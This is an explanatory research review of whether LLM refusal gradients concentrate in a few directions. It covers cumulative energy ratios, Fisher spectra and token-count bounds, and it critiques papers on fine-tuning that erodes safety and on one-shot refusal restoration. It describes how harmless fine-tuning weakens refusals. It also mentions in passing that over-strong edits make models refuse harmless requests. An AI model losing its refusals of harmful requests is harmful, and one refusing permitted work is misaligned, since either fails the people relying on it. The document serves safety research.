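# Do the gradients that make a language model refuse lie in a few directions, and can those directions be estimated?

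## What is a safety gradient, and what would it mean for such gradients to share a few directions?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline requests for harmful help. Researchers call the resulting model aligned. Anyone who has an aligned model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, such as arithmetic problems or call-centre transcripts, to make it better at one job.

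A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The gradient for a training example is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the model's error on that example would grow if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A safety gradient is the gradient for an example that pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the desired answer. A utility gradient comes from an ordinary task such as mathematics, code or summarisation.

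*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) report that safety gradients concentrate in a few directions. Both studies date from January 2026 and come from largely the same team. If they are right, anyone who fine-tunes a model could protect its refusals by monitoring a handful of directions among billions. But "concentrate in a few directions" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

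### The loss on a refusal

Training reduces an error called the loss. For a request x and a desired answer y, the usual loss is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Suppose the answer is a three-token refusal, and the model assigns its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole refusal then has probability 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. If fine-tuning on other data lowers the first probability to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.32, and the model will usually begin its reply some other way.

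The refusals are short and plain. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' *Safety at One Shot*, the user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the desired reply declines in a sentence and points to security guidelines. The safety gradient is g = ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), where x is the request, y is the desired reply, ℓ is the loss on that pair, and θ is all the model's weights.

Most weights in a language model sit in matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is a matrix of the same shape. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a model with seven billion parameters, has a gradient with about 16.8 million entries. Researchers can study this gradient as a matrix, keeping its row and column structure, or flatten it into a single vector with 16.8 million dimensions. Much of the confusion about safety subspaces comes from mixing up these two views.

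### Why the geometry matters

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, to summarise everyday dialogues. Its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fails to refuse, rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. Fine-tuning on school mathematics instead raised it to only 7.6%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness rose substantially after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this can happen.

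Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always erode refusals, though, and some of the apparent damage is an artefact of measurement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions went on to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

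When fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a model stop refusing, the training steps must have moved its weights in some direction that refusal depends on, even though the arithmetic problems have nothing to do with refusal. If there are only a few such directions, a developer might block movement along them and still let the model learn most of the arithmetic. If there are very many, blocking them all would also prevent much of that learning.

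### Comparing two gradients

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

A model with just two weights might have a safety gradient s = (4, 3) and a utility gradient u = (−3, 1). Their inner product is −12 + 3 = −9 and their cosine is −0.57. A negative inner product is called a gradient conflict. A training step on the utility task changes the weights by −ηu, where η is a small step size. To first order, this step changes the safety loss by −η(s · u) = +9η, which makes the model worse at refusing, and lowers the utility loss by 10η, which makes it better at the task.

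Gradient projection removes the conflict by subtracting the part of u that lies along s, which is (−9/25) × (4, 3) = (−1.44, −1.08). The remainder, (−1.56, 2.08), is perpendicular to s. A step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the utility loss, by 6.76η instead of 10η. To protect several directions, one finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them and subtracts the part of the update along each.

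The operation is not specific to safety. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues remove the parts of fine-tuning updates that conflict with the safety subspace. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the reverse, removing the parts of the safety gradient that lie along directions important for general ability. The guarantee holds only to first order, meaning for one small step from the current weights.

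### Counting directions inside a matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so one pattern over the rows (u) and one over the columns (v) determine every entry. For a weight matrix that turns inputs into outputs, v is a pattern in the inputs and u a pattern in the outputs. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. A matrix is exactly low-rank if only a few singular values are nonzero, but people also use the term loosely when a few are much larger than the rest.

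The cumulative energy ratio, CER(k), measures sharing in the loose sense. It is the sum of the squares of the k largest singular values, divided by the sum of the squares of all of them. If the singular values are 9, 3 and 1, their squares are 81, 9 and 1, which add up to 91, so CER(1) = 81/91 = 0.89 and CER(2) = 90/91 = 0.99. A hundred equal singular values would give CER(1) = 0.01 and CER(10) = 0.10. "Energy" here means the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. Squaring gives the largest singular values more weight. Without it, the largest value in the first example would hold 9/13 of the total, or 0.69.

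### Comparing two subspaces

A few directions together span a subspace, as two non-parallel arrows on a floor span the floor. Researchers often compare the leading directions of two gradients by subspace overlap instead of the cosine of the flattened gradients. They do so because, according to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), noise and many weak directions often dominate that cosine in a large model.

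We can measure how much two subspaces overlap by choosing mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span each one, k₁ for the first and k₂ for the second. The overlap score is the sum of the squared inner products between every vector in one set and every vector in the other, divided by the smaller of k₁ and k₂. It is 0 if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. For example, a floor and a wall that meet at right angles score 0.5, because each is two-dimensional and they share one direction, the line where they meet.

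The floor and the wall score one half, which is less than chance, because two planes placed at random in a three-dimensional room score two thirds on average. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected overlap of random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions as max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 20 directions in each subspace and d = 4,096, the expected overlap is 0.005, so a score of 0.8 would be remarkable. If one subspace had 1,000 directions, the expected overlap would be 0.24, so a score is nearly impossible to interpret without the dimensions of both subspaces.

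The score also ignores sign and singular values, which both matter here. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, so a gradient and its exact negative have overlap 1 and cosine −1. A direction that holds 80 per cent of the energy counts the same as one that holds 2 per cent, provided both are included in the subspace. The score also depends on which singular vectors are compared. Zhang and colleagues compare the left ones (the u's, or output patterns) in *Safety at One Shot*, whereas *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* uses the right ones (the v's, or input patterns). Two gradients with the same output pattern but perpendicular input patterns have an output-side overlap of 1, although their cosine when flattened is 0.

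### Four claims under one name

The phrase "low-rank safety subspace", with its near variants, covers at least these claims:

- **Single-gradient claim:** the gradient matrix of one refusal example has few large singular values.
- **Shared-direction claim:** the gradients of many different refusal examples point largely the same way.
- **Curvature claim:** the Fisher information matrix, computed on safety data, has few large eigenvalues.
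- **Weight-update claim:** the total change that alignment training made to the weights has few large components.

*Safety at One Shot* starts with the claim about a single gradient. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient for each weight matrix on one refusal pair, then take the SVD of each gradient.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, test the shared-direction claim. They flatten each harmful example's gradient into a row, stack the rows into one matrix, and apply the SVD to it. Their measure of concentration, the cumulative explained ratio, has the same formula and initials as the CER, but they compute it on this stack instead of a single gradient matrix. If N gradients of equal length all have cosine c with one another, the stack's CER(1) is (1 + (N − 1)c)/N. For a hundred examples, that is 0.505 when c = 0.5 and 0.109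 when c = 0.1. The stack's CER(1) is therefore roughly the typical cosine between examples, whereas the CER of a single gradient matrix contains no information about other examples.

A toy case makes the gap plain. Let a layer have a 2 × 2 weight matrix, and let two refusal examples, A and B, give these gradients:

| | Gradient matrix | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
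| Example B | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Each matrix has singular values 1 and 0, so its CER(1) is 1, the highest possible value. But the cosine between the two matrices is 0, and their stack has two equal singular values, which gives it a CER(1) of 0.5, the lowest possible for two examples. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has room for 16.8 million mutually perpendicular rank-one gradients, one for each entry. A thousand refusal examples could therefore each have a gradient with a CER(1) of 1, even if all the gradients were perpendicular to one another.

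Conversely, gradients can agree across examples without each one being concentrated in a few directions. If every example's gradient were the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the examples would agree perfectly, but each matrix would have its energy spread equally across all its directions.

The same toy case shows how an overlap score can mislead. The average of A and B has two equal singular values, so its output patterns span the whole plane. A's one output pattern lies in that plane, so the overlap between A and the average is 1, even though A and B share nothing. The random baseline, max(1, 2)/2, is also 1, which shows that the overlap is no higher than chance.

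The Fisher information matrix measures how much the model's output would change if the weights moved, whereas the gradient from a refusal example gives the direction in which that example pulls the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the matrix by taking the gradient of the log-probability of a response, multiplying it by its own transpose, and averaging over requests and the model's own responses. If the aligned model starts out optimal, as Springer and colleagues assume, a small weight change Δ reduces alignment by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. If F were diagonal, with entries 100 and 1, a step of length 0.1 would reduce alignment by 0.5 along the first axis and by 0.005 along the second. They take the leading eigenvectors of F, the directions in which movement reduces alignment most, as the sensitive subspace.

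The curvature claim is closely related to the shared-direction claim. If F were built from the gradients in a stack like that of Chen and colleagues, its leading eigenvectors would be the stack's leading right singular vectors. But the Fisher matrix averages over responses that the model itself produces, whereas a safety gradient uses a supplied refusal. The Fisher matrix also discards the sign of each gradient. For example, if two examples give gradients of +1 and −1 for a single weight, the average gradient is zero, so training on the pair doesn't move the weight. The average squared gradient is 1, however, and moving the weight either way would change the output. Springer and colleagues distinguish low-rank gradients from a low-rank Fisher matrix, and prove that under certain conditions low-rank gradients lead to a low-rank Fisher matrix.

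The weight-update claim requires only two sets of weights, not a gradient. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA, a method for safer fine-tuning, takes the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of its unaligned base as its safety subspace. *LSSF*, a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, uses "low-rank safety subspace" for the principal components of what it calls safety vectors. However, alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful, so the difference in weights includes those changes too. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore examine the update from general alignment separately from the update produced by training the base model only on safe responses.

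A weight update is also the sum of many steps, each with its own gradient, so its direction can differ from that of any one gradient. If someone walks three miles east and then four miles north, the cosine between the total displacement and the first leg is only 0.6. For this reason, *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) distinguishes the subspace of gradients at one moment in training from the total displacement of the weights. Some fine-tuning methods also cap the rank of the update in advance. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common one, trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. With a LoRA rank of 16, the update to each weight matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, whatever the data.

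The word has other uses too. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* obtains a "safety-sensitive subspace" by decomposing the aligned weights themselves. The refusal direction lies in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) rather than in its weights.

### The hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues make three claims, numbered as insights, in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Here we treat those claims as the hypothesis to be tested.

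The first claim is that safety gradients lie in a "low-rank subspace", whereas utility gradients spread over many more dimensions. The comparison is necessary because a high CER for refusals would not be specific to safety if gradients for mathematics or summarisation had an equally high CER. "Low-rank" could also refer either to each gradient alone or to many gradients together.

The second claim is that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated, so that fine-tuning on a task pushes against safety. Subspaces have no sign, so this must be a claim about the gradients inside them, that the inner product of a safety gradient and a utility gradient is often negative. If 20 directions out of 16.8 million carried all the safety in a layer, a random update would put on average about one part in 840,000 of its squared length into them, and fine-tuning on harmless data should barely affect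 refusals. Concentration alone therefore makes it harder to explain why such fine-tuning erodes refusals. Something has to steer ordinary training towards the sensitive directions, and systematic conflict between the gradients is one candidate. Springer and colleagues propose another, in which the curvature of the task's loss bends the training path towards those directions even if it avoided them at first.

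The third claim is that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction, the direction that safety gradients from many different examples have most in common. This depends on the shared-direction claim; the single-gradient claim is not enough. The direction estimated from example A in the toy case fully describes A's gradient but no part of B's. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues reason from the concentrated gradient of one refusal to the idea that different refusals push the model in almost the same direction. They treat this idea as an assumption and test it by measuring the subspace overlap between one example's gradient and the average gradient over their set of refusals.

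## How concentrated are the safety gradients that have been measured?

Of the four claims, the single-gradient claim has the most direct measurements behind it. They come from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026). Each layer of the models it studied has seven large weight matrices. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three (up, gate and down) belong to the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The paper plots the singular values of a refusal's gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat for all seven matrix types in every layer. Most are close to zero, and a few are far larger than the rest.

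They also computed the CER for four aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Singular values counted (k) | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Llama 2, the first ten directions each hold 7.5% of the gradient's energy on average, the next ten about 1.1% each, and directions 21 to 100 about 0.1% each. The first 20 together hold about 86%, whereas the 20 largest singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise hold just under 2% of its energy.

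The table gives one figure per model, but Llama 2 has 224 of these matrices, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the values. An average of 0.86 could mean that every matrix is near 0.86, or that half are at 0.99 and half at 0.73. The last row is not very informative for the key and value matrices in the three newer models. These matrices have at most 1,024 singular values (512 in Qwen), so the largest 1,000 hold all or nearly all of the energy regardless of the data.

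A bigger problem is that the table has no control. Every gradient in it is a safety gradient, although Zhang and colleagues write that safety gradients "consistently achieve the highest CERs". The preprint, including its appendices, contains no spectrum for an ordinary task, even though the team fine-tuned these models on arithmetic, database queries and dialogue summaries.

### What would count as unusually concentrated?

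Gradients for ordinary data are often concentrated too. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025), a study of privacy and not refusals, reports that the gradients of a network's linear layers generally have a low-rank structure during training. It plots a very rapid decay of singular values for a layer of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. The missing control, a comparison with ordinary data, would not be hard to run. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) already uses a related measure, the effective rank, on the layer-by-layer gradients of ordinary instruction and reasoning data.

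The choice of control can change the conclusion, as Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found for weight updates. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on four kinds of text and measured how much of each update's energy lay in its single largest direction:

| Training text | Energy in the largest direction |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers | 4.2% |
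| Wikipedia articles | 4.0% |
| Python code | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia with the words scrambled | 9.0% |
| No training (random noise) | 0.6% |

Training on Wikipedia or code gives nearly the same figure as instruction training, and scrambled text gives more than twice as much. The difference between the first and last rows therefore can't be attributed to a distinctive, structured mark that instruction training leaves on the weights. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the update was also most concentrated after training on scrambled text, at 21%.

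These weight updates are totals over hundreds or thousands of training steps, so they don't show what the CER of one arithmetic gradient would be. They do show that comparison with noise is a very weak test. They also show that a concentrated gradient implies little about how concentrated a weight update will be. Altaf's instruction update has 90% of its energy in 54% of the available directions, whereas a refusal gradient in Llama 3.1 has 92% of its energy in 20 directions.

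In the abstract of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues say that systematic measurements show safety gradients occupy far fewer dimensions than utility gradients. The abstract gives no ratios or ranks and doesn't name the utility tasks.

The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. They share a first author, Jiawen Zhang, and *Safety at One Shot* has seven authors, all of whom are among the other paper's ten.

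### Restoring refusals with the largest components

A large share of the energy need not mean a large share of the effect on behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a direct edit in *Safety at One Shot*. They started from a model that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning, took the gradient for a refusal, kept only the k largest components in each matrix, and moved the weights against them:

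W_new = W − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here W is one weight matrix, η is the learning rate, and α scales the whole edit. If k included every component and α were 1, the edit would be exactly one step of gradient descent on the refusal.

They report that k = 20 is enough to restore safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, and conclude that the "intrinsic dimension" of safety is below 20. The results in their appendix are slightly weaker, with refusal rates nearly matching the original at k = 50. Even 50 is only about 1.2% of the 4,096 singular values in one of Llama 2's matrices.

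The team also varied the size of the edit, α, on a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate stayed relatively high while α was small, then fell sharply to near zero once α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its performance on the task dropped quickly. The useful range was narrow, roughly 1.0 to 1.2.

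The 20-component edit is mainly evidence that a single gradient step on a single refusal can restore refusals, which belongs with one-shot recovery, and only secondarily evidence about the top 20 components. If the CER of 0.86 holds in every matrix of Llama 2, the cosine between the truncated gradient and the full one is the square root of the CER, or 0.93. To first order, the truncated step then lowers the refusal loss by 86% as much as the full step. Because the truncated step points in nearly the same direction as the full step and is nearly as long, it should restore refusals if the full step does.

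Zhang and colleagues do not report two useful controls. The first is a sharper test that would add only the remaining components, scaled up to the same length. If refusals still came back, the largest components would have no special role. The second would be an equally large edit built from the gradient of an unrelated short reply.

The size of the step is also hard to explain. The paper gives a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for one-shot fine-tuning and no separate value for the edit. If η is the same in both, and α = 1, then lowering the refusal loss by 1 would require, to first order, a gradient with a norm of about 240, whereas developers commonly clip gradients to a norm of 1 during training. A badly damaged model might have a very large gradient on a refusal, or η might be larger in the edit. The paper doesn't report the gradient's norm, which would show whether the gradient was large enough.

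### What the number 20 counts

The edit has 20 components per matrix. Llama 2 has 32 layers of seven matrices each, so the edit has 4,480 components across 224 matrices. Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers, so the same edit has 3,920 components.

Each component takes thousands of numbers to specify, because it consists of one pattern over a matrix's rows and another over its columns. Llama 2's attention matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, and its MLP matrices have sides of 4,096 and 11,008. All 4,480 pairs of patterns together take about 50 million numbers, as many as a rank-20 LoRA adapter on the same matrices. That is only 0.8% of the 6.5 billion weights in those matrices, so the edit is compact, but describing it takes far more than 20 numbers.

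Intrinsic dimension usually means the smallest number of freely adjustable coordinates with which training can reach nearly full performance on a task. This is its meaning in the work by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta from which Zhang and colleagues adapt their formula. The optimiser can choose a value for each coordinate, whereas in the refusal edit only α can be chosen, because the singular values of the gradient fix the proportions of all the components.

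If a gradient has two components of sizes 3 and 1, a search over two dimensions could use combinations such as (3, 1), (0, 2) or (−1, 5), but the edit can only use multiples of (3, 1), which all lie on one line. Similarly, the 4,480 components in Llama 2 add up to a single direction in the space of all the weights, and α sets how far to move along it. Raising k from 20 to 50 changes that direction slightly, but the edit can still only move along one line.

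The edit has one free coordinate and 4,480 components. The 20 describes the shape of the edit's single direction inside each matrix.

### Spectra from many examples at once

The Fisher information matrix combines gradients from many examples, so its spectrum is evidence about whether those gradients share directions. But its size makes it hard to work with. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the Fisher matrix has 16.8 million rows and as many columns.

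Springer and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating each weight matrix separately and compressing its gradients. They used 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. For each completion, they flattened the gradient and multiplied it by a random matrix of plus and minus ones to reduce it to 4,096 numbers. They built the Fisher matrix from these shorter vectors.

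Random projection of this kind nearly preserves lengths and angles. Two perpendicular gradients typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 after projection, which is too small to create a strong pattern that the original gradients lacked. The eigenvalues fell steeply in all seven matrix types, and the curves for different layers were almost identical.

This supports the curvature claim, but not very precisely. Springer and colleagues plot the eigenvalues without stating what share of the total the largest ones hold. Part of the drop in the curves is guaranteed, because 100 completions can give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. A safe completion can also be a harmless, helpful answer rather than a refusal. Like the CER table, the experiment has no ordinary task for comparison.

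Their proof that low-rank gradients lead to a low-rank Fisher matrix is also weaker than it may sound. It assumes that the output patterns of all the examples lie in one shared r-dimensional space, which the CER of a single gradient can't establish. For a d × d weight matrix, it then bounds the rank of the Fisher matrix by r × d. With r = 20 and d = 4,096, the bound is 81,920, or about 0.5% of the 16.8 million dimensions. This is low relative to the total, but it still allows far more than a few directions.

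A separate team has measured safety and utility side by side. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took 100 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o, and 100 school-level science questions with their correct answers. They computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix on both sets and kept its 64 largest eigenvalues. The measurements come from their baseline model, apparently Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

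| | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the largest eigenvalue | 0.491 | 0.271 |
| Share held by the five largest | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Share held by the largest, layer 30 only | 0.718 | 0.223 |
| Estimated rank | 8 | 11 |

Both spectra are concentrated. The refusal spectrum is more concentrated by a factor of 1.8 for the largest eigenvalue but only 1.3 for the five largest, and the estimated ranks of 8 and 11 are close. The gap is widest in the last few layers. This comparison is better evidence for the first claim of the hypothesis than the CER table, because it has a control and comes from different people. But it supports only a difference of degree, which is fairly modest outside the final layers, whereas the abstract of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* contrasts a low-rank subspace with a high-dimensional one. The comparison also uses only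 one utility task.

Guo and colleagues built their Fisher matrices from supplied answers, so the eigenvalues match, up to a constant, those of the matrix of dot products between the examples' gradients. The shares can therefore be converted into a measure of how similar the gradients are. Suppose all 100 gradients had equal length and the same cosine with one another. If the largest eigenvalue then made up 0.491 of the sum of the 64 largest, that cosine would be about 0.37. The share of 0.271 for science questions would imply about 0.18. Under these assumptions, the gradients for different refusals point in noticeably similar directions, though far from identical ones.

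Unequal gradient lengths could produce the same figure even if the gradients didn't agree in direction. If 99 gradients had length 1, one had length 10, and all were perpendicular, the long one alone would give the largest eigenvalue a share of 0.50. Rescaling every gradient to the same length would separate the two explanations, but Guo and colleagues' formula doesn't rescale. They also sum eigenvalues across weight matrices before dividing, so the matrices with the most curvature dominate the averages.

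Concentration is separate from the absolute amount of curvature. When Guo and colleagues trained the baseline model further on refusals, the largest safety eigenvalues fell by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Some fall is expected, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes surer of the refusal. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no choice controlled by one weight, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the gradient ten times smaller and its square a hundred times smaller. Springer and colleagues' explanation of why refusals are fragile requires curvature that is both concentrated in a few directions and large in those directions. The side-by-side spectra support the concentration, but the hundredfold fall suggests that further refusal training can greatly reduce the amount of curvature.

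## Why would refusal gradients be concentrated, and how much of it is automatic?

The steep spectra measured so far are partly a result of how gradients are computed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes them, gives every short text a low-rank gradient, including texts unrelated to refusal, such as a recipe. Training also seems to concentrate gradients, even in networks that have nothing to do with safety. Explanations specific to refusal need to account only for the concentration beyond these two effects.

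### The token bound

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector at every token position: zₜ = Wxₜ, where t numbers the positions. The loss depends on W only through these outputs. Let δₜ be the error vector at position t, which lists how fast the loss would grow if each entry of zₜ increased slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is the i-th entry of δₜ times the j-th entry of xₜ, summed over all positions. The whole gradient is therefore

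G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix. For example, if δ = (2, −1) and x = (1, 3), the term has rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3), and the second row is a multiple of the first. A sum of n such terms has rank at most n, which *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves for a text of n tokens. The rank is lower than n if some of the inputs or errors are linear combinations of the others.

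The n tokens include the request and the chat-format markers, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and errors flow back along the same path. The limit on rank is lower in the last layer, where the output at a position affects only the prediction at that position. All the matrices in that layer except key and value therefore receive errors only where the model is predicting a token of the reply, so a 12-token refusal gives each of those matrices a gradient of rank at most 12.

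The refusal example from *Safety at One Shot* has a seven-word request and a nine-word reply, perhaps 40 tokens with the chat markers. The gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix on a 40-token text has rank at most 40, out of a possible 4,096, so CER(40) must equal 1 whatever the text is about.

The bound doesn't determine how the energy divides among those 40 terms. If the terms were perpendicular and equally large, CER(10) would be 0.25 and CER(20) would be 0.50. The reported values for Llama 2 are 0.75 and 0.86, so something besides the bound must contribute to the concentration.

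One possible reason for the concentration is that the terms differ greatly in size. At the model's output, the error is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token, so its length is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that token. The tokens in the earlier three-token refusal have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so their errors are about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with squares of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. If the terms are perpendicular and the inputs equally long, the first token accounts for 83% of the energy. If fine-tuning then lowers the first probability to 0.05, its share rises to 95%. Any text with one surprising token would show the same pattern, whether or not it is a refusal.

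### Five per cent of the energy that shouldn't exist

The CER table in *Safety at One Shot* seems inconsistent with the token bound. CER(100) has to be exactly 1 for a 40-token example, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.95 for Llama 2 and slightly more for the other models. Llama 2 reaches only 0.99 even at k = 1,000.

A long system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, would add tokens and raise the bound. But a reported value of 0.99 means that some energy lies beyond the thousandth singular value, so the whole text would need more than 1,000 tokens. The system prompts that Zhang and colleagues print for their fine-tuning data are at most a few sentences long.

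Rounding explains the missing 5% even less well. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 changes each entry of a gradient by at most about 0.4%, so rounding errors hold no more than 0.0015% of the energy and can't put more than that beyond rank 40. The missing 5% is more than 3,000 times larger. Rounding could produce such a gap only if the format were much coarser or the gradient's entries were close to the smallest numbers the format can hold.

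The table's figures are easier to explain if the gradient is an average over many refusals. The team's safety set has 256 examples, and at 40 tokens each they would contribute 10,240 terms, enough that the number of terms would no longer limit the rank. Even 30 examples would allow a rank above 1,000. However, Zhang and colleagues define the safety gradient for a single example, and they state no batch, system prompt or number format for this table. The cause is therefore unknown, though anyone could test the single-example reading by computing one gradient with the team's published code.

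The table is weaker evidence if it describes single refusals, because a good part of the concentration is then automatic. If it describes an average over 256 refusals, the token bound explains none of the concentration, and a CER(20) of 0.86 would mean that thousands of terms share a small set of patterns.

### The sample bound

A Fisher matrix estimated from N examples has a similar limit. The estimate is

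F = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + g_Ng_Nᵀ)/N

where each g is one example's flattened gradient. Any direction perpendicular to all N gradients has an eigenvalue of zero, so F has rank at most N. The same limit applies to the stack of gradients that Chen and colleagues decompose.

Springer and colleagues built their compressed Fisher matrix from 100 completions, so at least 3,996 of its 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero, regardless of the texts. Even if the gradients were all perpendicular and equally long, the plot would show 100 equal eigenvalues followed by a sudden drop to zero.

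A hundred gradients have a rank of at most 100, which limits what the experiment can confirm. Springer and colleagues' theorem predicts that low-rank structure in activations carries over to the weights, and they take the steep spectrum as a sign of this. But the theorem allows a rank in the tens of thousands, so any hundred gradients would satisfy its bound. Only the spectrum's shape within the first 100 eigenvalues is informative.

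Guo and colleagues used as many science questions as refusals, so the sample bound can't explain the difference between the two sets. Adding examples could show whether a small estimated rank comes from the data or from the sample size. If the estimate stays near 8 as the number of refusals grows from 100 to 1,000, the refusals share a few directions, but if it grows in proportion, the sample was too small.

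### Concentration in other networks

Gradients can also concentrate across an entire dataset, where neither bound is tight. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers and compared the gradient with the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. For a task with k classes, the share of the gradient's energy in the k leading eigenvectors began small and rose close to 1 early in training, so with ten classes, ten directions held nearly all of the gradient.

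They also tried random labels, which a network can only memorize. Here they measured the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient, which is high when the gradient lies among the leading eigenvectors. It was 0.86 with random labels and 0.96 with real ones, so the concentration didn't depend on the network learning anything meaningful.

Other researchers have used such low-rank structure in work unrelated to refusals. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found in 2020 that adjusting only 200 numbers brought a language model to 90% of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. GaLore, a training method from 2024, saves memory by projecting each weight matrix's gradient onto a smaller subspace.

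A network can learn mostly outside the directions where its gradient is concentrated. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained small networks, including a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences, until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the leading Hessian directions. When they then restricted every update to those directions, the loss stopped falling and, over a long run, slowly rose. When they instead removed those directions from every update, training went on as well as before, although this discarded most of each update.

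Song and colleagues show how this can happen with a two-weight example. Let the loss be ½(1000x² + y²), a valley with steep walls along x and a gentle slope along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so x accounts for 99.8% of its squared length. But x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, and the rest can be reduced only by moving along y. Training on small random batches keeps pushing the weights slightly up the steep walls, so the gradient keeps pointing back across the valley. In their experiments at small learning rates, the alignment vanished when they computed each gradient on all the data.

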